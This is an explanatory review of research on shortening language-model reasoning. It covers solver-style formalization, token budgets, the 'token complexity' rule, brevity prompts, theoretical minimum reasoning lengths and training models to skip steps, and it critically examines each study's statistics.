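Translation can also lose facts that people take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives the example of two statements, that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. A solver given only these statements cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because it also needs the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A sentence-by-sentence explanation could skip those facts and still reach the right conclusion. The equation-only version of PaLM's problem about dogs and birds failed similarly because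 it left out how many legs each animal has.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

Reasoning models write a trace before the program, and this trace can be long even when the program is short. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models on scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the traces contained attempts to solve the problem, and these attempts took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 26,572 reasoning tokens per problem.

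Most programs then solved the problem again from scratch. But 9% of those that ran took some or all of the answer from the trace, and 47 of the 1,791 only printed an answer the model had already found. Running such a program does not protect against mistakes. When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, while 32% of the programs that searched independently were.

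Of 84 independent programs written after a wrong answer in the trace, 37 produced the same wrong answer. A likely explanation is that the model had misread the problems and encoded the same misreadings in the programs.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. A better remedy was to replace the names, times and durations in the question with placeholders and give the program the real values only when it ran. On two kinds of scheduling problem, this removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy. The traces did not always get shorter. Qwen's reasoning grew by 54%, apparently because the model spent more effort preparing for values it did not have.

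### Cutting the steps short

Code might also hold up better than prose when a model runs out of tokens. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 under five conditions:

- code only, with the answer taken from running it
- prose comments only
- a mixture of code and comments
- no written reasoning
- ordinary free-form reasoning

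They first measured how many tokens each model used in each condition, then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. The capped tests used AIME problems. These are the most striking comparisons:

| Model | Tokens allowed | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | No reasoning: 67% | Free-form: 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | Code: 43% | Comments: 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | Code: 47% | Comments: 0% |
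| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | No reasoning: 47% | Free-form: 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | No reasoning: 53% | Free-form: 17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | Free-form: 83% | Code: 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 30% | Code or comments: 90% | Mixture: 80% |

Grok's accuracy barely fell, and was 97% with free-form reasoning at 70% of its normal tokens. GPT-5.1 scored only 10% to 27% when limited to 30% of its normal tokens.

All these percentages are consistent with a test of 30 problems. If so, Gemini's 43% with code would be 13 correct answers, one fewer than its 47%. The gap between 13 and zero is too large to attribute to chance, but Grok's score with the mixture would be lower by three problems, which is weak evidence for Su and colleagues' conclusion that switching between code and prose wastes tokens.

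They suggest that code holds up when cut short because an unfinished loop still shows what the program was meant to do. But they took the answers from running the code, and a program that stops halfway usually fails or prints nothing, so Gemini's 13 correct programs were more likely complete ones short enough to fit under the cap. The interpreter also did the calculations for these programs, whereas the comments had to spell them out. Each cap was a percentage of the tokens that condition normally used, so 30% for code and 30% for comments could be very different numbers of tokens.

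Su and colleagues also conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads models, since DeepSeek did better with no reasoning than with half of its usual reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the cap cut off some answers along with the last steps, because free-form reasoning puts the answer at the end. We can't separate the two explanations without knowing how many responses ended without an answer.

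The scores without reasoning are also odd. A bare answer is only a few tokens long, so 30% of that length should leave almost no room for the answer, yet DeepSeek got 47% right. Its responses in that condition probably contained more than an answer.

These results are a better argument against setting a low token limit on a model that reasons at length than against asking a model to be brief, since they don't show how the models would do if asked. A model that writes five-word drafts can still include every step and finish with an answer, whereas a model cut off at half its usual length loses whatever it would have written next. Beiser and colleagues saw the same problem when they limited DeepSeek-R1 to 2,048 tokens instead of 20,480. Its average with first-order logic fell from 85% to 21%, and even with ASP, the language it handled best, from 89% to 48%.

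## Whether length or notation decides accuracy

When a compact notation lowers accuracy, the cause could be the notation or the smaller number of tokens. Lee, Che and Peng (2025) argue in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* that length explains nearly all of the drop. If so, the choice between bullets, drafts and equations hardly matters, and a user only has to decide how many tokens to allow. Otherwise, some notations should be clearly more accurate than others at the same length, such as 60 tokens.

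### Early limits on length

Chain of Draft limits the length of each step, but earlier methods shortened the answer as a whole. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, added "Be concise" to a chain-of-thought prompt and shortened its single exemplar. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, this roughly halved the length of the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall accuracy barely changed, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks fell by 27.69%. GPT-4's accuracy on those benchmarks did not fall significantly.

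Constrained CoT, a method from Nayab and colleagues, adds an instruction to keep the answer within a certain number of words, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set the limit in tokens and found that models follow it only loosely. On one word problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues think that a model given a limit it cannot meet goes back to reasoning at length.

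One method has the model estimate a suitable token budget for each question before answering it. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, this cut the average answer from 318 tokens to 77 and raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.5%. On college-level problems, it cut the average from 676 tokens to 260, but accuracy fell from 78% to 70%.

To search for the best token budget, Han and colleagues assumed that each question has a minimum budget, below which the model always fails and above which it always succeeds. This held for 90.91% of a sample of GSM8K questions, which is the percentage for 10 out of 11, so the sample may have been small. Lee and colleagues' theory is similar, but it concerns the number of tokens a model writes, not the number it is told to write.

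### Thirty-one prompts on one curve

Lee and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro Math, with 500 questions from each. They wrote 31 prompts, all without exemplars. Nine give a general instruction, for example to use only bullet points, use only numbers or equations, ignore grammar, abbreviate words or respond in Chinese. The other 22 limit the number of words, letters, tokens, steps or Chinese characters.

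These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro Math, with average output tokens in brackets:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |
| Think step by step | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |
| Be concise | 80% (415) | 78% (227) | 77% (443) |
| Respond in Chinese | 75% (326) | 76% (311) | 74% (363) |
| Only numbers or equations | 79% (222) | 77% (130) | 63% (304) |
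| No proper grammar | 79% (189) | 77% (173) | 68% (217) |
| Only bullet points | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length, almost all the prompts fell close to a single curve for each model and benchmark. The fit was best for stronger models and easier benchmarks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning affects accuracy far more than its composition. They add that the text must still be reasonably informative, because they would expect blank space to do worse.

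The choice of prompts makes this less surprising. A model can meet a limit on words, letters or steps by shortening its ordinary prose, so we would expect the 22 prompts that set such limits to give similar curves. Only about six prompts test a different way of writing. Accuracy also changes little with length over much of the curve. GPT-4o scored between 75% and 81% with every prompt in the table except "answer only", although the longest answers were more than three times as long as the shortest.

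### Token complexity

The curve describes averages over hundreds of questions. Lee and colleagues also propose a stricter rule for individual questions. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, with only 2 of the 31 prompts as exceptions. They call this minimum the question's token complexity. If tᵢₖ is the number of tokens the model writes for question i under prompt k, and τᵢ is the token complexity of that question, the rule is:

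```
The answer is correct if and only if tᵢₖ ≥ τᵢ
```

The threshold can differ between models, but it must be the same for all prompts given the same model and question. Under this rule, one notation therefore cannot be more accurate than another at the same length.

Suppose a model answers three questions, once in bullets and once in full sentences:

| Question | Token complexity | Bullets | Full sentences |
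|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 tokens, correct | 110 tokens, correct |
| B | 60 | 50 tokens, wrong | 160 tokens, correct |
| C | 150 | 90 tokens, wrong | 210 tokens, correct |
| Average | 77 | 60 tokens, 33% | 160 tokens, 100% |

According to the rule, the model failed on question B because its answer was 10 tokens too short, and the bullets did not contribute to the failure.

In practice, nobody knows a question's token complexity in advance. To estimate it, Lee and colleagues try the length of each of the model's 31 answers as the threshold and keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. If predicting that every answer is wrong works better, they set the threshold to infinity. Any finite estimate is therefore the length of one of the answers. With only the two answers to question B above, the estimate would be 160, well above the true value of 60. With 31 answers, the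 gap is usually smaller.

The estimated thresholds correctly classified 94% to 97% of answers on GSM8K and 90% to 93% on the other two benchmarks, depending on the model. They also predicted each prompt's overall accuracy with an average error of 1.4% to 6.3%.

These figures make the rule look more predictive than it is, because Lee and colleagues tested the thresholds on the same answers they had used to estimate them. A stronger test would estimate thresholds from some of the prompts and predict the results of the others. The rule is also always right on any question that a model always or never solves, even if length has no effect. GPT-4o's average accuracy on GSM8K was 92.6% across the eight prompts that Lee and colleagues list in detail, so always predicting a correct answer, regardless of length, would be right about 93% of the time for those prompts. The threshold rule was right 97%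 of the time across all 31 prompts.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affects accuracy mainly on questions a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length.

### How much shorter answers could be

If each question has a minimum length, the cheapest way to get the best possible accuracy is to write exactly that much for every question the model can solve, and nothing for the rest. Lee and colleagues use this to calculate a lower bound on average length:

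```
Bound = (sum of τᵢ over solvable questions) / (number of all questions)
```

In the example above, the bound is 77 tokens, less than half of what the full sentences used for the same accuracy. If the model could use fewer tokens, it should solve the questions with the lowest token complexity first. Solving only questions A and B would take 80 tokens, or 27 on average across the three questions. This is less than half the length of the bullets and would give twice as many correct answers.

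These are the average token counts for GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Step by step | "Be concise" | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 635 | 505 | 172 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 586 | 415 | 121 |
| GSM8K | 266 | 190 | 24 |

On MATH-500, asking GPT-4o to be concise made its answers 1.26 times shorter, while answers at the bound would be 3.7 times shorter. Across all five models and three benchmarks, the "be concise" prompt made answers 1.2 to 1.5 times shorter, compared with 2.6 to 11.2 times at the bound.

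Some of the difference comes from questions that no prompt reliably solves, which count as zero tokens in the 172-token figure but at full length in the 635-token figure. GPT-4o got 27% of MATH-500 wrong when it reasoned step by step. To reach the bound, a model would need to recognise these questions before starting and know the minimum length for all the others. Lee and colleagues think it unlikely that any prompt will reach it.

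*Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates the possible token savings differently, by having OpenAI's o3 model write the shortest solutions it can to some mathematics problems. Two of these took 35 and 46 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini's solutions took 148 and 181, about four times as many. But o3 may have found its solutions through much longer hidden reasoning, so we don't know whether GPT-4o-mini could solve the problems in so few tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) instead proves minimum lengths mathematically for certain tasks.

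To get closer to the bound, a model has to write more on hard questions and less on easy ones. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro Math with Han and colleagues' method, which estimates a budget before answering. This method used more tokens than the instruction to ignore grammar and was slightly less accurate. The two methods matched length to difficulty about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.54 between answer length and token complexity. GPT-4o evidently adjusts the length of its answers to the question without being told to.

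Another method came much closer to the bound. The model first gives an answer without steps, then writes out steps only if that answer is wrong. But this requires a perfect way to check answers, which users rarely have.

### Same length, different accuracy

Lee and colleagues' own results include several large departures from the curve. In each row below, the less accurate answers were at least as long as the more accurate ones:

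| Model and benchmark | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU-Pro Math | Bullets: 70.0% (194) | Numbers only: 63.4% (304) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | Bullets: 96.2% (80) | Numbers only: 89.6% (81) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | Be concise: 67.0% (475) | Step by step: 55.4% (549) |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU-Pro Math | Numbers only: 68.8% (189) | Abbreviations: 56.6% (259) |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | Bullets: 92.2% (97) | Abbreviations: 72.8% (121) |

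The gap in the first row could be due to chance. With 500 questions, it is a little over twice its standard error, and with many pairs of prompts to compare, a few gaps of that size would not be surprising. But the 19-point gap in the last row is more than eight times its standard error, far too large for chance.

Length alone can be a misleading guide to accuracy, as abbreviations show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortened the start of one solution to "Slvng fr rdr f Z18", which saves letters but probably not tokens, because tokenizers tend to split unusual spellings into more pieces. On MMLU-Pro Math, GPT-4o used 275 tokens when told to abbreviate words and 189 when told to ignore grammar. With abbreviations, the extra tokens added no reasoning, and accuracy was 5 points lower.

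The stronger models were less sensitive to notation. On GSM8K, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 92.8% and 97.8% with all seven listed prompts that allowed reasoning, while average answer length ranged from 66 to 266 tokens. GPT-4o's step-by-step answers were the longest and had the lowest score. Length mattered little here too, as long as the model wrote some steps.

Aytes and colleagues' tests of Sketch-of-Thought provide another comparison at nearly equal length. GPT-4o scored 84.55% with 57 tokens of sketches and 78.41% with 60 tokens of drafts, but 2 of the 15 datasets account for most of that gap. One is PubMedQA, where drafts scored 12%, probably because of a problem with the form of the answers. The other is StrategyQA, where sketches scored 94.9% and drafts 78.0%. On the remaining 13 datasets, sketches were only 2 points ahead on average.

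The small Llama models are a better counterexample to the idea that length alone decides accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.8% with 83 tokens of sketches and 54.2% with 80 tokens of drafts. Llama 3.2 11B scored 69.1% with 78 tokens of sketches and 55.8% with 73 tokens of drafts.

### Why the results differ

Exemplars could explain much of this. Lee and colleagues used none, so their prompts differed only in a short instruction. In Aytes and colleagues' tests, the sketch prompt had the more relevant exemplars and asked for one calculation per line. A small model may need this guidance to write down the right intermediate results.

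Aytes and colleagues' test of Constrained CoT helps to separate the effect of symbols from the effect of length. The prompt limited the whole answer to 45 words of ordinary language and, like the prompt for drafts, had one mathematics exemplar. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1% with 92 tokens and Llama 3.2 11B scored 70.2% with 83, slightly higher than with sketches. So these models did not need symbols to do well at this length, and the drafts' five-word limit on each step seems to have hurt them. Qwen2.5-32B did better with sketches, scoring 95.8% with 103 tokens, compared with 83.8% with 86 tokens under the 45-word limit.

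The five-word limit did not always reduce accuracy in this way. In their tests of SketchThinker-R1, Zhang and colleagues compared drafts with a limit on the whole answer, using four sets of questions about images. Both methods averaged between 63 and 77 tokens on every set, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.1 points. This supports Lee and colleagues, although the two notations are similar, since both prompts ask for short prose.

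The type of task may also matter. Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they say the pattern may not hold for common sense, code or open-ended writing. In Aytes and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44 tokens on two sets of science questions, Worldtree and QASC, under the 45-word limit. It scored 96.4% on Worldtree and 29.1% on QASC, compared with 94.9% and 78.0% when it used full sentences. The steep fall on QASC alone may be another problem with the form of the answers, which can make a notation look less accurate than it is.

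The most likely explanation for the curve is that longer answers usually contain more of the intermediate results a model needs. A 10-token answer to a hard question has no room for them, while a 200-token answer often does, whether it uses bullets or equations. Once an answer contains these results, extra words add little. This explanation would also fit Wang and Reid's finding that accuracy barely changed between long and short answers with the same plan. Length would then be a rough measure of content, and a notation would fall below the curve when it uses tokens on odd spellings or leaves out facts the model cannot supply itself. Lee and colleagues did not count the intermediate results in the answers, so their data cannot confirm this explanation.

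### When longer answers do worse

Reasoning models often do worse in their longest answers, although under the token complexity rule, a model that has written enough to solve a question should still solve it if it writes more. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak.

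DeepSeek-R1 probably gave its long answers to harder questions, so their errors don't show that length causes mistakes. *To Think or Not to Think* avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question, using questions that a model solves only sometimes. Accuracy was highest when the reasoning was close to the average length of the correct answers, or slightly shorter, and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. *SEER* (2025) also found that a 7-billion-parameter model's failed answers to one programming problem tended to be longer than its correct ones, with median lengths of 9,489 and 8,296 tokens.

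Wang and Reid point out that even on a single question, a long answer may be a sign that the model is having difficulty. But failed attempts can also end early. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens on the easiest level of problems and 54,800 on the hardest.

Accuracy changes most abruptly with length when software cuts answers off. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a cap of 256 tokens stopped answers before they were finished, and raising it to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, with 1,319 questions, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none and made one correct answer wrong.

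A limit in the prompt lets the model finish, but it can still reduce accuracy. *From Long to Short* (2025) limited the number of steps Llama 3.1 8B could take on MATH-500. The answers became shorter as the limit tightened, but under tight limits they tended to be brief at the expense of correctness.

### Does brevity make large models more accurate?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, claims that brevity can greatly improve accuracy. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found that small models did better than large ones on 115 problems (7.7%). Three small and four large models then answered those 115 problems under two further conditions. One condition asked for brief answers, with under 50 words on mathematics, at most 10 words on reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice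 questions. The other allowed no reasoning.

| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Median tokens, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

Large models gained 26 points from the brief prompts, while small models lost 3. Hakim concludes that large models write too much on these problems and that the extra text causes mistakes.

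But Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, which makes some improvement likely under any new prompt. Suppose four models each have an 80% chance of solving any problem, and we keep only the problems that at least two of them miss. We would keep 18% of the problems, and the models' average accuracy on those would be 46%. If we then reworded the questions and the models again had an 80% chance of solving each one, accuracy would rise by 34 points, even though the new wording was no better than the old.

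Real models' mistakes are less random than this, since some problems are hard for all of them. The calculation shows that selection could produce a gain as large as Hakim's, but not that it did. Repeating the original prompt would not reveal the effect, because Hakim had the models always choose the most likely next token, so they would make the same mistakes again. A better control would be a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity.

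The choice of models adds to the problem. Hakim acknowledges picking large models partly because they tend to overthink, and calls the resulting reduction in the gap an upper bound.

Selection also explains the answer-only results better than overthinking does. Without written reasoning, large models gained 21 points and small models lost 15. We would expect this pattern if large models had been unlucky on these problems and small models lucky, although small models may also depend more on written steps.

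The brief prompts also changed the form of the answer. For multiple-choice questions (68 of the 115 problems), the original prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for a letter. The marking program looked for a letter and counted unclear answers as wrong, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to mark. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the original prompt already specified the form of the answer, and the gap between small and large models grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this to reading questions needing more elaboration.

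Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is reassuring for the full set of problems but less so for the 115 selected ones, because misreading a large model's answer makes a problem more likely to be selected.

Hakim did not test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26 points on 7.7% of the problems adds 2 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both lost more than 4 points on GSM8K when prompted to write drafts instead of full sentences.

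## Where compressed steps lose information

A compact notation can leave out wording that repeats the question or links sentences, because no later step uses it. But leaving out an intermediate result can remove information that later steps depend on. For example, if one step finds that 150 litres are left in a tank, the next calculation may use that number, which the question doesn't give. If the notation omits it, the model has to work it out again without writing it down.

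### How much a short note can hold

The number of tokens sets an upper limit on how much information the notes can carry. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, state it for L tokens from a vocabulary of V:

```
Information in the notes ≤ L × log2(V) bits
```

With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so 40 tokens can carry about 664 bits. The five results in the tank problem are whole numbers below 1,000, which take about 10 bits each, or 50 in total. Even the single 20-token equation could have held all five, but it left out four.

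The amount of information a model's notes can hold is rarely the limit in short problems, and it is a poor measure of how useful the notes are. The question already determines every number in the solution. After "15*6 =", for example, a good model is almost certain that the next token is "90", so that token carries almost no information in the technical sense. Writing it still helps because later steps don't have to calculate it again. Notes are too short when they leave too much computation between one written token and the next, or when the model can't recover what it needs from them.

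Jin, Li and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks also suggest that content matters more than length. Structured plans of about 200 to 700 tokens gave 85% to 95% of the accuracy of reasoning traces about ten times as long. GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, so the two differed in model as well as length. When the template stayed the same and only the model writing the plans changed, GPT-5-Mini's plans raised the share of correct programs by 7.5% compared with plans from a 7-billion-parameter model.

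### Why some notes have to grow with the input

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues prove minimum lengths for the reasoning that certain problems need. These proofs concern how the minimum grows with input length, whereas Lee and colleagues estimated a minimum for individual questions from models' answers.

The proofs use a simplified description of a language model, the bounded attention prefix oracle. Imagine cutting the text at any point into an earlier and a later part. To produce the next token, the model has to combine information from both, but only two things can cross the cut:

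- a summary of the earlier part, at most a bits long, which the model computes before it sees the later part
- up to b individual tokens from the earlier part, which the model can choose after it sees the later part

A problem is easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the cut falls. Deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s is easy, because a one-bit summary (odd or even so far) is enough. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1s, is hard because the summary would need to hold the number of 1s so far, which takes more bits as the list grows.

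Written steps get around this. The same limits apply to every new token, but the model can also use what it has already written.

To prove that majority needs long notes, Tomlinson and colleagues suppose that some method solves it with a number of written tokens that grows more slowly than the input. They then construct two inputs that the method can't tell apart. With a two-bit summary, the argument goes like this:

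1. Fill most of the earlier part with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, placed wherever the method would look. Each written token allows only b lookups. If the input is long and the notes are short, these decoys can absorb every lookup.
2. Add five more bits to the earlier part, containing between one and five 1s. That makes five versions, but a two-bit summary has only four possible values, so at least two versions share a summary.
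3. Suppose those two versions have four 1s and three 1s. Choose a later part with two 1s and three 0s. The decoys cancel out, which leaves six 1s out of ten in one input (a majority) and five out of ten in the other (not a majority).
4. The method has the same summary, the same lookups and the same later part for both inputs. It therefore writes the same first token, the same second token and eventually the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

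To avoid this, the method must write enough tokens for its lookups to get past the decoys, so its notes must grow at least in proportion to the input. Tomlinson and colleagues prove similar results for two other problems. Triplet matching is the problem of deciding whether any two numbers in a list, together with the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another, and solving it requires notes that grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

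The paper also gives methods that come close to these minimums. For triplet matching, the notes grow in direct proportion to the length of the input. The method for majority needs slightly longer notes because it writes each count in binary. This part of the paper uses a stricter model, because in the original one, copying out the input a second time would be enough to solve any problem.

### A running count

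Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. In full sentences, one step might be "The third bit is 1, so there are now two 1s among three bits", which takes about 20 tokens. GPT-5.2 used a more compact form in one of the published examples, writing the number of 1s and the number of bits so far. For these seven bits, it would look like this:

```
1/1; 1/2; 2/3; 3/4; 3/5; 3/6; 4/7
```

Since 4 is more than half of 7, the answer is yes. We could shorten this further by writing only the running count of 1s, as 1 1 2 3 3 3 4. That takes about two tokens per step, a tenth of the sentence version, but it still needs one entry per bit, so a list of 700 bits would need 700 entries.

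The model might be able to count ten bits at a time and write 70 entries. The proof allows this because it concerns how the number of entries grows, not the exact count. But a model with fixed limits can't keep making the blocks larger, so it still needs more steps as the list grows, even if compact notation shortens each one.

This is another reason to prefer a limit on each step, as in Chain of Draft, to a limit on the whole answer.

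Some hard problems need notes that grow more slowly. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read. With the list 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, we start at position 1 and read 4, go to position 4 and read 3, then go to position 3 and read 5. The notes are just "4, 3, 5". Following 100 jumps through a list of 10,000 entries takes only about 100 tokens, because the notes grow with the number of jumps, not the length of the list. Chains of facts such as "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won" are similar, which may be part of why arrows work well for them.

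### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 examples of each problem at each size. With hidden reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. With hidden reasoning on, it was right almost every time, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the longest majority and matching problems, or more than 80 per item, and its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. On easy problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2's token use levelled off.

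This growth is consistent with the proofs, but tests that fix the word count are better evidence, because a model may otherwise write more than it needs. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy was almost perfect even on the largest inputs, where the model had about two words per item. Notes can therefore be much shorter on inputs of this size, but any fixed length should eventually be too short as inputs grow.

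The majority task was a poor test of written steps because GPT-5.2 often jumped to a total or refused to write out its count. In one wrong answer, the only apparent step was a statement that counting the 1s "gives 13", with none of the running counts that would make the total reliable.

The proofs assume that real models have fixed limits of this kind, and they don't cover tool use. With a Python interpreter, the model could write `sum(bits) > len(bits)/2`, which is the same length for any list.

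### Training a model to skip steps

Some researchers go further and train models to replace written steps with internal vectors. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li et al., 2026) analyses why this works better on some tasks than on others. It uses order-r interactions, in which a result depends on r inputs together and no smaller group of those inputs gives any information about it.

Their main example is parity, here in the form of multiplying together inputs that are each +1 or −1. Suppose the inputs are +1, −1, −1 and −1. Knowing three of them doesn't help, because the fourth can still flip the sign of the product, so this is an order-4 interaction. Written steps break it into order-2 interactions:

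```
(+1) × (−1) = −1
(−1) × (−1) = +1
(−1) × (+1) = −1
```

Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that the training signal for an order-r interaction shrinks in proportion to m⁻ʳ, where m is the length of the context. The number of training examples needed grows roughly as m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. Ignoring constants, a context of 10 tokens requires 100 examples for order 2 and a million for order 4.

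On 16-bit parity, a standard method of training on hidden reasoning steps needed up to 314,000 training steps to reach perfect accuracy. When Li and colleagues also trained the hidden reasoning steps to match the written ones they replaced, the method needed at most 33,400. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from losing the intermediate state.

One argument is that common-sense questions often have shortcuts. A model can go from "Louvre" to "Europe" by association without working through Paris and France. Arithmetic has fewer shortcuts because the result depends on several values. Statistics from common-sense and mathematics datasets, including StrategyQA and GSM8K, support the distinction.

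These results concern how hard it is to train models to skip steps, not the effect of prompting for shorter steps. A prompted model may already have learned to combine some steps, and it can still write down the others.

### Which steps are necessary?

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, define useful notes with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what helps to predict something else. Call the prompt X, the notes Z and the correct answer Y. The original method assumes that the answer depends on the prompt only through the notes. But a language model can still read the prompt while it answers, so Massoli and colleagues maximise this instead:

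```
I(Z; Y | X) − β × I(X; Z)
```

I(Z; Y | X) measures how much the notes help predict the answer when the prompt is available. I(X; Z) measures how much information the notes share with the prompt, and β sets the penalty for that overlap. By this definition, "the tank starts with 240 litres" is redundant because the prompt contains it. "150 left" is worth keeping if it makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

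To train models this way, Massoli and colleagues penalize each token according to how improbable it is under another language model. They prove that an ordinary length penalty is the special case in which every token gets the same penalty. But improbable tokens can be important. A new result is usually less probable than a stock phrase and so gets a larger penalty, and only the reward for correct answers discourages the model from dropping it. Still, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics by 1.5 points and shortened its reasoning by about 24%. A model trained to meet target lengths lost 13.8 points on the 2024 AIME, but its reasoning was also much shorter, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

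Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define necessity by experiment. A chain of steps is sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To find out whether one of its steps is necessary, they remove it, have a model continue in a different way, and repeat this k times. Another model then scores each new chain:

```
Necessity of a step ≈ 1 − average score of the k new chains
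```

One of their questions asks for 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose we remove the step 99² = 9,801 and only two of ten new chains succeed. If successes score 1 and failures 0, the step's necessity is 0.8. Yu and colleagues keep the steps that score above a chosen threshold. These are their results for Qwen2.5-72B, before and after pruning:

| Benchmark | Words | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 114 → 27 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
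| CommonsenseQA | 109 → 90 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 282 → 169 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME | 531 → 523 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The procedure could remove three-quarters of the text on GSM8K but almost none on AIME. The gains in accuracy are less informative, because the procedure uses the correct answer to decide what to keep. A model solving a new problem doesn't have that answer, so Yu and colleagues instead use the pruned chains as exemplars and training data.

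Under either definition, whether a step is necessary depends on the model, since a strong model can often reconstruct a step that a weak one needs. Both definitions are also based mainly on how notes affect the final answer, which can hide other kinds of damage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that training models to reason more briefly often made them less safe, more likely to invent facts or less reliable in other languages. They point out that most evaluations of such methods measure only accuracy and token savings.

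### Errors after shortening

Most published error analyses concern models trained to shorten their reasoning, not models prompted to use a compact notation. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) compared answers to MATH-500 before and after such training. Some correct answers became wrong because the model had dropped a useful intermediate step. Others went from wrong to correct, apparently because the model had dropped misleading steps. The average score can therefore stay the same even when individual answers have changed in both directions.

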